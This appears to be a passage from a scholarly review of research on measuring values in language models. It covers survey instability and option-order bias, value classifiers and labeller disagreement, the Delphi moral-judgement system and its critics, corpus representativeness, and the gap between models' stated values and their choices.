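Everything so far assumes that a model would give much the same answers if asked in another way. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to choose one of the listed options, for instance by forbidding any other reply. When the researchers stopped forcing a choice, the models gave substantively different answers. The answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in a different way, paraphrased the prompt, or let the models reply at length.

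This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a chatbot will tell its users, because users rarely ask it to fill in a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the answers are meaningless. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing Rozado (2024), in which models leaned in the same political direction across a range of tests. Both findings can be true, because a model might lean left in every format but by very different amounts. A researcher could then report the direction but should be wary of the size of the lean.

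The most damaging evidence about the order of options comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which put 25 questions from a yearly US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. All the models favoured whichever answer was labelled A, small models most strongly.

Suppose a model picks option A 90 per cent of the time, whatever the question. When it is asked for its sex, its answers seem to represent a population that is 90 per cent male if "male" is listed first, and 90 per cent female if "female" is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by averaging each model's answers over the possible orders of the options, which in this example gives 50 per cent for each sex. That is close to the truth, but averaging the same model's answers would also suggest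 that half of respondents had given birth in the past year.

After the correction, the models that had only learned to predict text split their answers almost evenly among the options on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but on average their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. This training tended to bring answers closer to the census only in models with over 70 billion parameters.

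These results suggest a simple explanation for some of the earlier findings. If a model answers more or less at random, it will seem to best represent the group whose answers are most evenly spread. With three options, a random model scores 0.95 for a group that splits 40, 30 and 30 per cent, but only 0.70 for one that splits 70, 20 and 10. A researcher might conclude that the training data contained more text by the first group, although random answers carry no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion surveys that earlier researchers had used. Santurkar and colleagues had got similar results when they repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a model that answers at random will do so in any order.

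This criticism has limits. A model has no sex or health insurance, so its random answers to census questions are hardly surprising, and it may have more basis for answering a question about abortion. The criticism also applies poorly to a model like text-davinci-003, which gave nearly all the probability to one option, unless its choice changed with the order of the options. It applies best to the older models trained only to predict text.

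Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option, neither of which changes a question's meaning. To judge the size of the effects, they converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. The format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that.

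One step on a four-point scale is 0.33 after the conversion, so a model would reach 0.114 if its answers moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. The true shifts may be larger than reported, because the published formula multiplies each average by its share of the sample. If the sample were split into two equal parts, this would halve every difference.

This standard is somewhat harsh, because a country's figure averages many people whose individual inconsistencies largely cancel out. One Brazilian who took the survey twice might also move by more than 0.114. But researchers compare models with countries, and if a model's answers move further than the distance between countries, researchers can't tell which country it resembles.

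Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that a direct question might miss. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to compare or rate 600 pairs. These preferences depended on the format too. In another test, Khan's team revisited a study by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria. The forced choice had produced a ranking of nationalities, but the main findings did not hold up when the model could also say it was indifferent.

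People tend to favour options near the start of a list, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favoured the option labelled A even when it was not in first place. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested other changes, such as adding typing errors to the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues summarise related work from the same year as finding that models' response biases are generally unlike people's. The techniques that pollsters developed to reduce human biases may therefore not work on models.

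### A stable core of values?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that researchers have focused too much on single answers. They accept that a model's answers fluctuate, but argue that the answers have a stable centre, which they call the model's values. To find it, they gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, setting each item against 625 backgrounds that combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They then converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, did the same for the survey's 95,000 human respondents, and compared the two.

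Zhang and colleagues use another form of the Wasserstein distance, which combines the gap between two groups' average answers with the difference in how widely their answers spread. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from the gap in averages. Many models' answers also varied less than those of any national population. The researchers conclude that models don't reflect the diversity of human values and have converged instead on a narrow, idealised core of their own.

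The study is impressively large, but its size doesn't answer the earlier objections. The backgrounds change the situation a question describes. Someone who has just lost her savings may reasonably give a different answer about security, so a change in a model's answer to such a prompt is not a fault. The stability problem is about changes that should make no difference, such as reversing the options, and Zhang and colleagues' main results include no test of those. A shared habit, such as favouring the first option or the middle of the scale, could also push many models to the same unusual place on the map, which would look like a common set of values. The habit would cancel out only if agreeing raised a value's score on some items and lowered it equally on others.

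The comparison of spread is also doubtful. The spread in a country's answers comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from asking the same model under different circumstances. One person who took the survey 625 times would probably vary less than her country does, so a small spread would not show that a model is unlike a human. The backgrounds also describe a person in a situation, so the models were partly playing a role, while the human respondents answered as themselves. This makes it harder to separate a model's own answers from its simulation of someone else.

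Some of the models lie within the human range. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types, and the rarest, about a tenth of the sample, lies 0.691 from the average of all respondents. Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.643) are closer to the average than this type is, while GPT-5 (0.974) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505) are further away.

The best evidence for some kind of structure is that the backgrounds affected some values more than others. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. This resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that some models barely shift when prompted to reject benevolence or universalism. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that developers have trained some values into models more firmly than others, which is a narrower and more believable claim than that models have a stable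 core of values.

### Ranking instead of rating

A respondent who rates statements one at a time can call all of them important, so separate ratings measure priorities less well than a Q-sort, a method from the 1950s in which each person sorts statements into columns with a fixed number of places. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a Q-sort in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, with 140 statements about values and nine columns running from the highest priority to the lowest. The top and bottom columns held eight statements each, and the middle column held 28.

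Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements. Zheng and colleagues grouped people who had sorted them similarly and found three shared viewpoints, which they named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The sample is too small to show how common each viewpoint is, but Q-sorts aren't meant to measure that. Researchers can use them to study whose values a model expresses by comparing it with groups of people who share priorities, instead of groups who share an age or nationality.

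Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a fixed rule assigned the ranked statements to the nine columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two settings for the randomness of its output. At the less random setting, the average correlation between one model's repeated sorts ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 to 1.00 for two Qwen models and one Gemini model. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat this as a measure of reliability, not of similarity to people, because a model that returned the statements in the order it received them would also score 1.00.

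Wording still mattered. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, and its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. Some of that could be noise, because GPT-5.1 was inconsistent even with identical prompts and they ran each wording only three times. But if single runs correlate at about 0.48, a standard formula gives the correlation to expect between averages of three runs:

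(3 × 0.48) / (1 + 2 × 0.48) ≈ 0.73

The observed figures are far below this, so the paraphrase itself changed the model's priorities. The paper reports this test only for the least consistent of the twelve models, so the others may do better.

Zheng and colleagues' main measure of how closely a model resembles people is hard to interpret. It compares how the three human viewpoints differ with how repeated runs of the same model differ, and the differences between runs may be little more than random variation in the model's output. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to zero, but it gave almost identical rankings every time, so there was hardly any variation to compare. The researchers could not calculate a score for the models whose rankings did not vary at all.

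In a simpler comparison, they correlated each model's average ranking with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matched best. The typical correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so none of the models closely resembled any of the viewpoints. The two measures also tended to give different results for which models were most like people, so a developer's choice of the most humanlike model would depend on the measure used.

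Q-sorts avoid some of the problems with multiple choice, because a model can't favour the letter A or pick a middle option for everything. But they force a choice even more than the Political Compass Test does, since a model has to rank 140 statements even if it has no consistent way to order them. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the rankings predict what a model does when someone like the pharmacist asks it for advice.

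## Can a society's values be read from its texts?

People express values when they complain about neighbours, praise colleagues and argue about politics, and they do much of this in writing. A researcher who could read values from such texts would not have to worry that the order of options in a survey might affect the answers. But she would need a way to label far more text than people could read, and some reason to think that what people write represents what their society values.

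### Teaching a classifier to find values

A classifier is a model that assigns labels to text. Researchers usually train one to find values in five steps:

1. They choose a list of values and collect passages of text.
2. People read each passage and rate how strongly it expresses each value.
3. The researchers combine the ratings into one label per passage, often by averaging or by majority vote.
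4. The model predicts a label for each passage, and training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the people's labels.
5. The researchers test the model on passages that were not in the training data.

Suppose three hospital workers read the message "I'd leave it, if I were you" and rate its benevolence from 0 to 6. One reads it as a threat and gives it 0, another gives it 1, and the third reads it as kind advice and gives it 5. The model learns to predict the average, 2, which none of them gave. Averaging makes sense if the message has one correct rating and the workers made mistakes in finding it, but it makes less sense if they understood the message differently.

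In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured how often readers differ in this way. They paid 281 Americans to install a browser extension that copied 265,442 posts from their X feeds. They used GPT-4o to remove unsuitable posts and find examples of rarer values, then had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each on Schwartz's 19 narrower values. The ratings covered 5,211 posts. The raters first completed a short training exercise and passed a test on what some of the values meant.

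Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare two sets of ratings for a post. The correlation is 1 if both sets rank the 19 values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A reader and GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| A reader and another reader | 0.201 |
| A reader and the average of the other readers | 0.260 |
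| A reader and GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A reader and a model adjusted to that reader | 0.334 |

Readers all saw universal concern in the post "Not every disability is visible!", and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some saw in the post's reminder not to assume too much about other people.

The correlations make the disagreement look worse than it was, because most ratings were 0. If two readers each find one value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 ratings, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If neither finds any value, they agree completely, but the correlation cannot be calculated and the post drops out. The rating procedure may also have added to the disagreement. Readers first marked which broad groups of values were present and then saw the narrower values only in those groups, so a single "no"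 set a whole group to 0. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise comparing the figures with one another rather than treating them as absolute scores.

On the original scale, a reader's rating differed from the average of the other readers' ratings by 1.1 points. The difference was 1.6 for humility and for caring but 0.4 for personal security, perhaps because few posts related to security. Readers could well agree less about an ordinary feed, because GPT-4o had already removed more than a third of the public posts as too hard to understand, in some cases because they depended on outside context.

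Some of the disagreement was related to the labellers' own values and politics. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly labellers held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Republicans were more likely than others to see humility and hedonism. The choice of labellers can therefore change which values a classifier finds, much as the choice of raters can change what a reward model learns.

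### What changes when the model knows the reader

Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts with high agreement. They then added a second model for each value, which predicted how a particular reader would rate a post by combining GPT-4o's predictions with that reader's answers to 25 calibration questions. They chose the questions that people had disagreed about most in an earlier test.

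Its ratings agreed with a reader's 66 per cent better than another person's did, though the correlation was still only 0.334. About three quarters of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from training it on what readers agreed about, before the researchers adjusted anything for individuals. This suggests that readers share more than the low agreement between pairs implies. The test used posts the system had not seen in training, but the system had already learned from other ratings by the same readers. It might do worse for a newcomer who had answered only the 25 questions.

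A model can appear more accurate than a person just by predicting the group's average. If four readers rate a post 0, 0, 6 and 6, each is 4 points from the average of the other three. A model that predicts 3 matches the group's average, although no reader gave that rating. This partly explains why the trained GPT-4o was on average 0.76 points from the consensus, while individual readers were 1.1 points away.

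Noisy labels can still be useful for comparing large groups. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Van der Meer and colleagues used a classifier to build value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. Differences between users' profiles were associated with how much those users disagreed. In 2024, Borenstein and colleagues found a strongly negative attitude to conformity in forums about veganism and abolishing the monarchy, and an association between the value of tradition in Reddit posts and how conservative an American state was. Such patterns would be surprising if the labels were pure noise. But averaging over millions of comments doesn't remove errors in the same direction, and a classifier trained on one group's understanding of "tradition" will apply it to everyone.

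### Delphi

A value label shows what a text expresses, but not whether people would approve. The best-known attempt to predict approval is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in an action and received a short moral judgement. *Delphi* (2021), the paper that introduced it, notes that helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. A simple rule about helping friends would get one of these cases wrong, so the researchers trained a model on a very large number of examples instead of writing rules.

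In the journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe combining four existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million examples. Most came from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb that crowdworkers had written about everyday situations. The researchers turned these rules into questions and answers, and often made several examples from one rule. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to agree with the first and disagree with the second. They also added context to some actions and varied the grammar and punctuation. The 1.7 million examples therefore contain fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements.

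Delphi started from a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained further on common-sense questions. The extra training helped because moral judgements often depend on facts. For example, someone has to know about electricity to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin. Delphi classified each situation as good, bad or up to the individual, and produced a phrase such as "it's rude".

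Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2 to 79.5 per cent for general language models up to GPT-4. They describe this as matching crowdworkers' labels, but in the test three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible. This is easier than matching a label, because "it's rude" and "it's okay" can both be plausible answers about the same act.

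Delphi handled some changes of context well. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It also rejected exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new situations to test this more systematically. When they added a detail, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

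The public soon found cases that the researchers hadn't thought of. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from Delphi. It answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. The website had a disclaimer within days, and later required users to accept a set of terms. The researchers found other weaknesses themselves. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi did poorly on unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. It also called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

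To test Delphi for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall and with about 6 per cent of those about social class and wealth, but with none of those about gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent.

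The effect of "should" suggests another explanation for some of the disagreements, all of which were counted as bias. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a moral principle or a report of how a country treats poor people, and as a report it is sometimes false. Delphi had no way to show which meaning its answer was about. However, the errors about homeless people and people from North Korea persisted after the wording was changed.

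### A prediction or a verdict?

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that systems like Delphi would be unsafe no matter how accurate they became. Their main objection is that Delphi's creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe, but built it to tell users that an act is wrong. In their view, any system that produces moral judgements also creates and reinforces norms. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of their critique, points out that the creators' plan for a machine ethics system ended with a stage called "Judge".

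The objection works against Delphi's answers, but less well against its training. "Most of our crowdworkers would call this rude" is a prediction that a survey could check, whereas "it's rude" is a judgement of the act. Training of this kind doesn't force a developer to choose the second. It applies the same penalty as the training of a reward model, here to each person's judgement. Suppose 70 of 100 people call an act wrong and 30 call it okay. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of p, its average penalty is

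penalty = −0.7 log(p) − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest, at about 0.61, when p is 0.7. If the model is almost certain that the act is wrong, so that p is 0.99, the penalty is about 1.39. So if the data contain several people's judgements of each situation, training rewards a model for learning how those people were divided. Users don't see that division when the developer shows them only the most likely answer.

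Talat and colleagues accept that a representative set of judgements might be useful for describing a population's views, provided that researchers justify the method against surveys, ethnography and experiments. A developer who reported the 70–30 split, and said whose views it came from, would be much closer to describing a population's views. Reporting this would not help where a program acts on the prediction without showing it to anyone. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing program, and others have used it to steer a program away from harmful actions in a text-based game. Both uses made the predicted opinion of some crowdworkers the standard of good behaviour.

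The crowd's opinion may also be a bad standard. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no true value for a crowd's average to approach, unlike the weight of an ox, which the average guess came close to in a famous contest. They mention prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model could predict that prejudice perfectly, but repeating it as advice would still be wrong. They describe the result as "populism without democracy", because it relies on majorities but gives nobody a chance to take part or object. A user who disputes Delphi's answer has nobody to argue with who could defend the judgement or change their mind, as a crowdworker could.

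Their other major objection is that Delphi received situations with almost no context. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what someone wants, what would serve her goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be ethical. Some of Delphi's judgements were not about morality. It called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral. Talat and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. If people's choices depend on how a dilemma is presented, even perfect predictions of how they judge written situations could be a poor guide to what they would do in real ones.

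Users could give Delphi more context, as the bear examples show. The pharmacist could type "reporting a colleague's mistake", then add that the mistake could have killed a patient and that the hospital dismisses people for mistakes. But she would have to know which details mattered, and Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine this in advance. A current chatbot can ask her what happened before giving advice, as a friend would, and the objection is weaker against a chatbot that does this than against a system that judges a single line.

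### What the researchers changed

In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues concede much of this. They say the judgements came mainly from educated white Americans and that publishing them does not mean endorsing them. They also say Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions, and leave theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should do so. They still call the Norm Bank a moral textbook for machines, a phrase Talat and colleagues had objected to because a model that only describes opinions does not need a textbook.

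Jiang and colleagues defend learning from examples by citing John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could present many people with moral cases and look for patterns in their judgements. They argue that this leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would. They also defend including judgements like "it's rude", citing recent work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This is a reasonable defence of including manners, but it doesn't account for the soy milk example.

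Rawls later argued that principles should also correct people's judgements, and Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. For one of them, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about race, gender and other identities, and had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections cut the model's disagreement with the statements of human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

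The other system, DelphiHybrid, splits a situation into parts and collects Delphi's judgement of each. It then applies rules such as "do not kill", which the researchers took from the philosopher Bernard Gert, and selects the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rates "achieve a greater good" as positive, but the judgement of "mass genocide" and the rule against killing outweigh it. DelphiHybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions that users devised to make Delphi fail, and 2.0 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank.

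Both systems depend on decisions made by the researchers rather than a crowd. They chose the Universal Declaration as the test and Gert's rules as the correction, and they decided which topics needed more data. This undermines their claim that learning from a crowd keeps their own values largely out of the system. But critics can at least read and dispute Gert's rules. Talat and colleagues wanted that kind of scrutiny, which was not possible with Delphi.

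### Whose language, and on what occasion?

Delphi's limits come partly from the texts and people its creators chose. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that every corpus, or collection of texts, is a sample of some variety of language, and that a language model trained on that corpus models that variety, even if its developers don't know what the variety is. Three things define a variety: who produces the language (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period).

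Register is easy to overlook, but the same people can express different values in different registers. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a hospital's pharmacists value. Their code of conduct is mostly about safety and honesty, and their incident reports are about procedure. In private messages during a night shift, they may write more about loyalty and about which managers to avoid. A classifier could label all three collections accurately and find different values in each. A researcher who had only the code of conduct might conclude that pharmacists care little about loyalty.

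The Norm Bank covers a narrow range of dialects and registers. Two datasets, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories, supplied about 97 per cent of its judgements. According to Talat and colleagues, much or all of the source material for both came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were at fault. Crowdworkers wrote the judgements, and where the datasets reported their demographics, the great majority were white Americans. A model trained on this material may predict fairly well what American crowdworkers think of a quarrel between flatmates, but there is little reason to expect it to predict what people in India think of someone's table manners.

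Grieve and colleagues propose balancing the corpus. They believe a society's values appear in how its members use language, so a model trained on a fair sample of dialects and registers should be better aligned with the society as a whole. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with hypothetical models and do not test it.

Weighting texts to match a population is also hard, because some groups write much less than others. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a population but produces 1 per cent of its text. To give the group a 10 per cent share of the corpus, a developer would have to count each of its texts 11 times. This would also multiply any peculiarities of the few members who write, and those members may differ from the rest of the group in age, education or confidence.

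### People, habits and ideals

Better sampling can, in principle, reduce the problem of missing people. Sampling matters for how a model describes a group as well as for whether it understands the group's language. Grieve and colleagues argue that models portray some groups badly partly because the training data contain too little text by those groups about themselves. Delphi's worst results on human rights concerned poor and homeless people, which fits this argument, although nobody has shown that a lack of such text was the cause.

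Adding more writers does not solve the separate problem of conduct that nobody writes down. If every pharmacist checks each dose twice, none has a reason to mention it. Dosing errors lead to reports, lawsuits and news stories, while a correct dose is recorded with a signature at most. A model trained on these texts could easily learn that pharmacists ought to check doses, yet badly underestimate how many do. Text may therefore be better evidence of what Bicchieri calls normative expectations than of what she calls empirical expectations. A researcher who watched the pharmacists for a week would see the checks directly.

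Even a complete record of what people say and do would not show that any of it is right. Grieve and colleagues accept this, noting that a model trained on a perfectly balanced corpus of English could still produce racist text because some English text is racist. They suggest giving extra weight to the language of disadvantaged groups, or of groups whose outlook society wishes to encourage. But a corpus can't supply those weights. If the developer chooses them, her own view of what society should encourage becomes part of the model, and she needs to defend it as she would a written principle.

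### What arguments leave behind

Large corpora contain quarrels, reasons, apologies and punishments as well as the opinions that the critique tends to focus on. This matters most for unwritten rules, because people often write a rule down when someone breaks it. If a pharmacist stopped checking doses, a rule that nobody had needed to mention might then appear in a complaint, an inquiry and perhaps a newspaper article.

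Texts also preserve the views of people who lost the argument at the time. Talat and colleagues give the example of slavery, which people once widely justified and now condemn, and argue that such changes require disagreement. Much of that disagreement took place in writing. A model trained on texts from a period when slavery was legal could therefore learn the case against it as well as the majority's opinion, even though an average of opinions would have supported the majority.

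One result from Delphi gives this reply some experimental support. With only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or roughly 1,700, the model reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.2 per cent with all of them. So few examples can't have covered most of the situations in the test. Much of what the model needed must have come from its earlier training on ordinary text and common-sense questions. The measure is coarse, since it tests mainly whether the model predicts approval or disapproval, and many of the cases are easy. But the result suggests that general text, including text nobody had labelled for the purpose, contains a lot of information about what Americans approve of.

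Delphi lost context largely because of its designers' choices. Someone who posts on "Am I the Asshole" usually explains what happened, and other users argue about it and give reasons. The Norm Bank reduced this to a brief description and a short judgement. Talat and colleagues are right that these descriptions leave out a great deal, but their criticism does not show that the original discussions lacked the information. A language model that learns from the whole discussion has access to much more of it, though it may not use it well.

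The reply works less well for norms that people enforce silently. Colleagues can stop inviting someone to lunch without writing down why. Other people avoid the situation, as the Ik hunters did. The written record also depends on who can safely complain. A hospital that punishes people for reporting errors will have few error reports, and a model trained on its records could wrongly represent errors there as rare.

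## Do models learn values or only their surface signs?

Even if texts contain plenty of information about a society's values, a model may learn only the surface features that go with those values, such as the tone of good advice. Researchers have to deliberately separate the two to find out which the model has learned.

### Separating a value from a style

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, did this with invented users. In one example, the user of a healthcare assistant keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. A good assistant would then recommend any doctor who explains things well, but a poor one might recommend family doctors regardless of how they talk to patients.

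The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as not harming others and making up for past mistakes, and five are the values in Schwartz's theory that concern other people. It also uses 20 pairs of opposite styles, such as formal and informal address, which crowdworkers had rated as shallow preferences. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers choose two values, two opposite styles and a setting, such as law or education.
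2. A language model writes a series of choices between two AI tools. One tool always has the first value and the first style, and the other always has the second value and the second style. The user picks the first tool every time.
3. The researchers put 5, 20 or 40 of these choices in a prompt.
4. They add a new choice with the styles swapped, and the model under test predicts which tool the user will pick.

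In one example, the user needs a tool to analyse contracts. The first tool adapts to the user and tries to avoid harming the people involved, but may leave past errors uncorrected. The second uses a fixed method and corrects its past errors. If the user keeps choosing the first, she may care about avoiding harm or may just like tools that adapt. The test swaps the styles, so the tool that avoids harm now has a fixed method and the one that corrects errors adapts. A model that has learned the value will predict that she chooses the tool that avoids harm, while a model that has learned the style will predict that she chooses the one that adapts.

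Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta predicted the choice that fitted the value only 30 per cent of the time. They predicted the choice that fitted the style the other 70 per cent of the time, more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and telling them explicitly to go by the value. The table shows how often five of the models, and all nine together, followed the value.

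| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| All nine models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Reasoning made the results worse, apparently because it often focused on the styles. Using a larger model did not help either. In five comparisons of larger and smaller models from the same family, the smaller one followed the value more often in three, and the average difference was only seven percentage points. The value itself made more difference, with the models following tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism 42 per cent.

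### What the 30 per cent means

A user who cares about avoiding harm would make exactly the choices in the prompt, and so would a user who likes adaptive tools. Bayes' rule shows what a model can learn from such choices:

P(value | choices) / P(style | choices) = [P(choices | value) / P(choices | style)] × [P(value) / P(style)]

Both explanations predict the same choices, so the ratio in the first pair of square brackets is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. This would explain why 40 examples gave almost the same result as 5. The 30 per cent measures what the models assume about users when the evidence fits both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest a similar reading.

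This assumption isn't obviously wrong. A lawyer could reasonably care more about whether a tool behaves predictably than about which virtue it emphasises. The style may also look like the real difference between the options, because the styles are opposites but the values are compatible, and most people would want a tool that both avoids harm and corrects its errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value is not always the reasonable prediction. They checked their materials with people, but none of these checks included the main task. In one, participants who had been told which value a user preferred predicted the matching choice 91 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how well they would have done if they had to infer the value from the examples.

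With explicit instructions, the rate still rose only to 33 per cent, which is harder to excuse because the model had been told what to follow. Yet the models did well when the prompt named the values that the options expressed. They seem able to recognise a value but bad at working out which one lies behind a series of choices, which is a weakness in an assistant that is supposed to learn from its user's habits.

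The experiment is weaker evidence about training, because the models saw the examples in a prompt and weren't trained on the choices. In real preference data, value and style don't always go together, and the exceptions help a model tell which one a user follows. Suppose a model starts out 30 per cent confident that a user follows the value rather than the style, then sees her choose the harm-avoiding tool although its method is fixed. If someone who follows the value would do this 90 per cent of the time and someone who follows the style 10 per cent, the model should now be 79 per cent confident (0.27 / 0.34). The benchmark has no such exceptions, so it can't show whether models learn from them. It also tests only whether a model can predict a user's choices, which the model could do without sharing the user's values.

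### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares what seven models say about their own values with the actions they choose. The tasks covered 56 specific values from Schwartz's research and 132 settings, each pairing a country with a topic, such as work in India. In the first task, a model rated how far it agreed with a value, or how much it resembled a person who held it. In the second, it chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

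In one case, a model rejected social power at work in India, then chose the action of making decisions for a team and enforcing its deadlines. Such mismatches made up between 14 and 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases for each model. Shen and colleagues give more prominence to a second measure, the F1 score, which here depends on the values a model rejects:

F1 = 2 × (cases rejected in both tasks) / (rejections in task one + rejections in task two)

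GPT-4o-mini scored best, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo worst, at 0.18. Shen and colleagues point out that random answers would score about 0.3, because the models rejected only 20 to 30 per cent of the values.

The gap looks large in the scores and small in the mismatch rates, but both are affected by how often the models agreed. A model that always chose the action expressing the value would match its stated values most of the time, even if its choices did not depend on them. The published counts imply that GPT-3.5-turbo almost always did so, in about 97 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, comes to roughly 0.14 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. Stated values and choices are therefore clearly related in GPT-4o-mini, though far from consistent.

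Some of the mismatches may not be inconsistencies. One model endorsed loyalty but, in a scene about religion in the United States, chose to publicly criticise members of its group when it disagreed with them. The action's description contrasted this with "unwavering support", which many loyal people would also refuse to give. A single action is weak evidence about one value, given the trade-offs between values that Schwartz describes. Most of the mismatches also look harmless. One of the researchers sorted 7,106 of them by the risks they might pose, and the published risk counts add up to only 480.

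Psychologists have documented a gap between values and actions in people too, especially in environmental behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite research on recycling among students in Hong Kong, and mention cognitive, contextual and social factors that stop people from acting on their values. Acting on a value usually takes effort or carries risk. Someone who believes in recycling may live far from the nearest bin, and a pharmacist who values honesty may fear her manager. A model that picks between two sentences faces no such obstacle, so its gap needs a different explanation, such as the wording of the actions. It is hard to compare the size of the gap in people and models, because Shen and colleagues gave their two tasks only to models.

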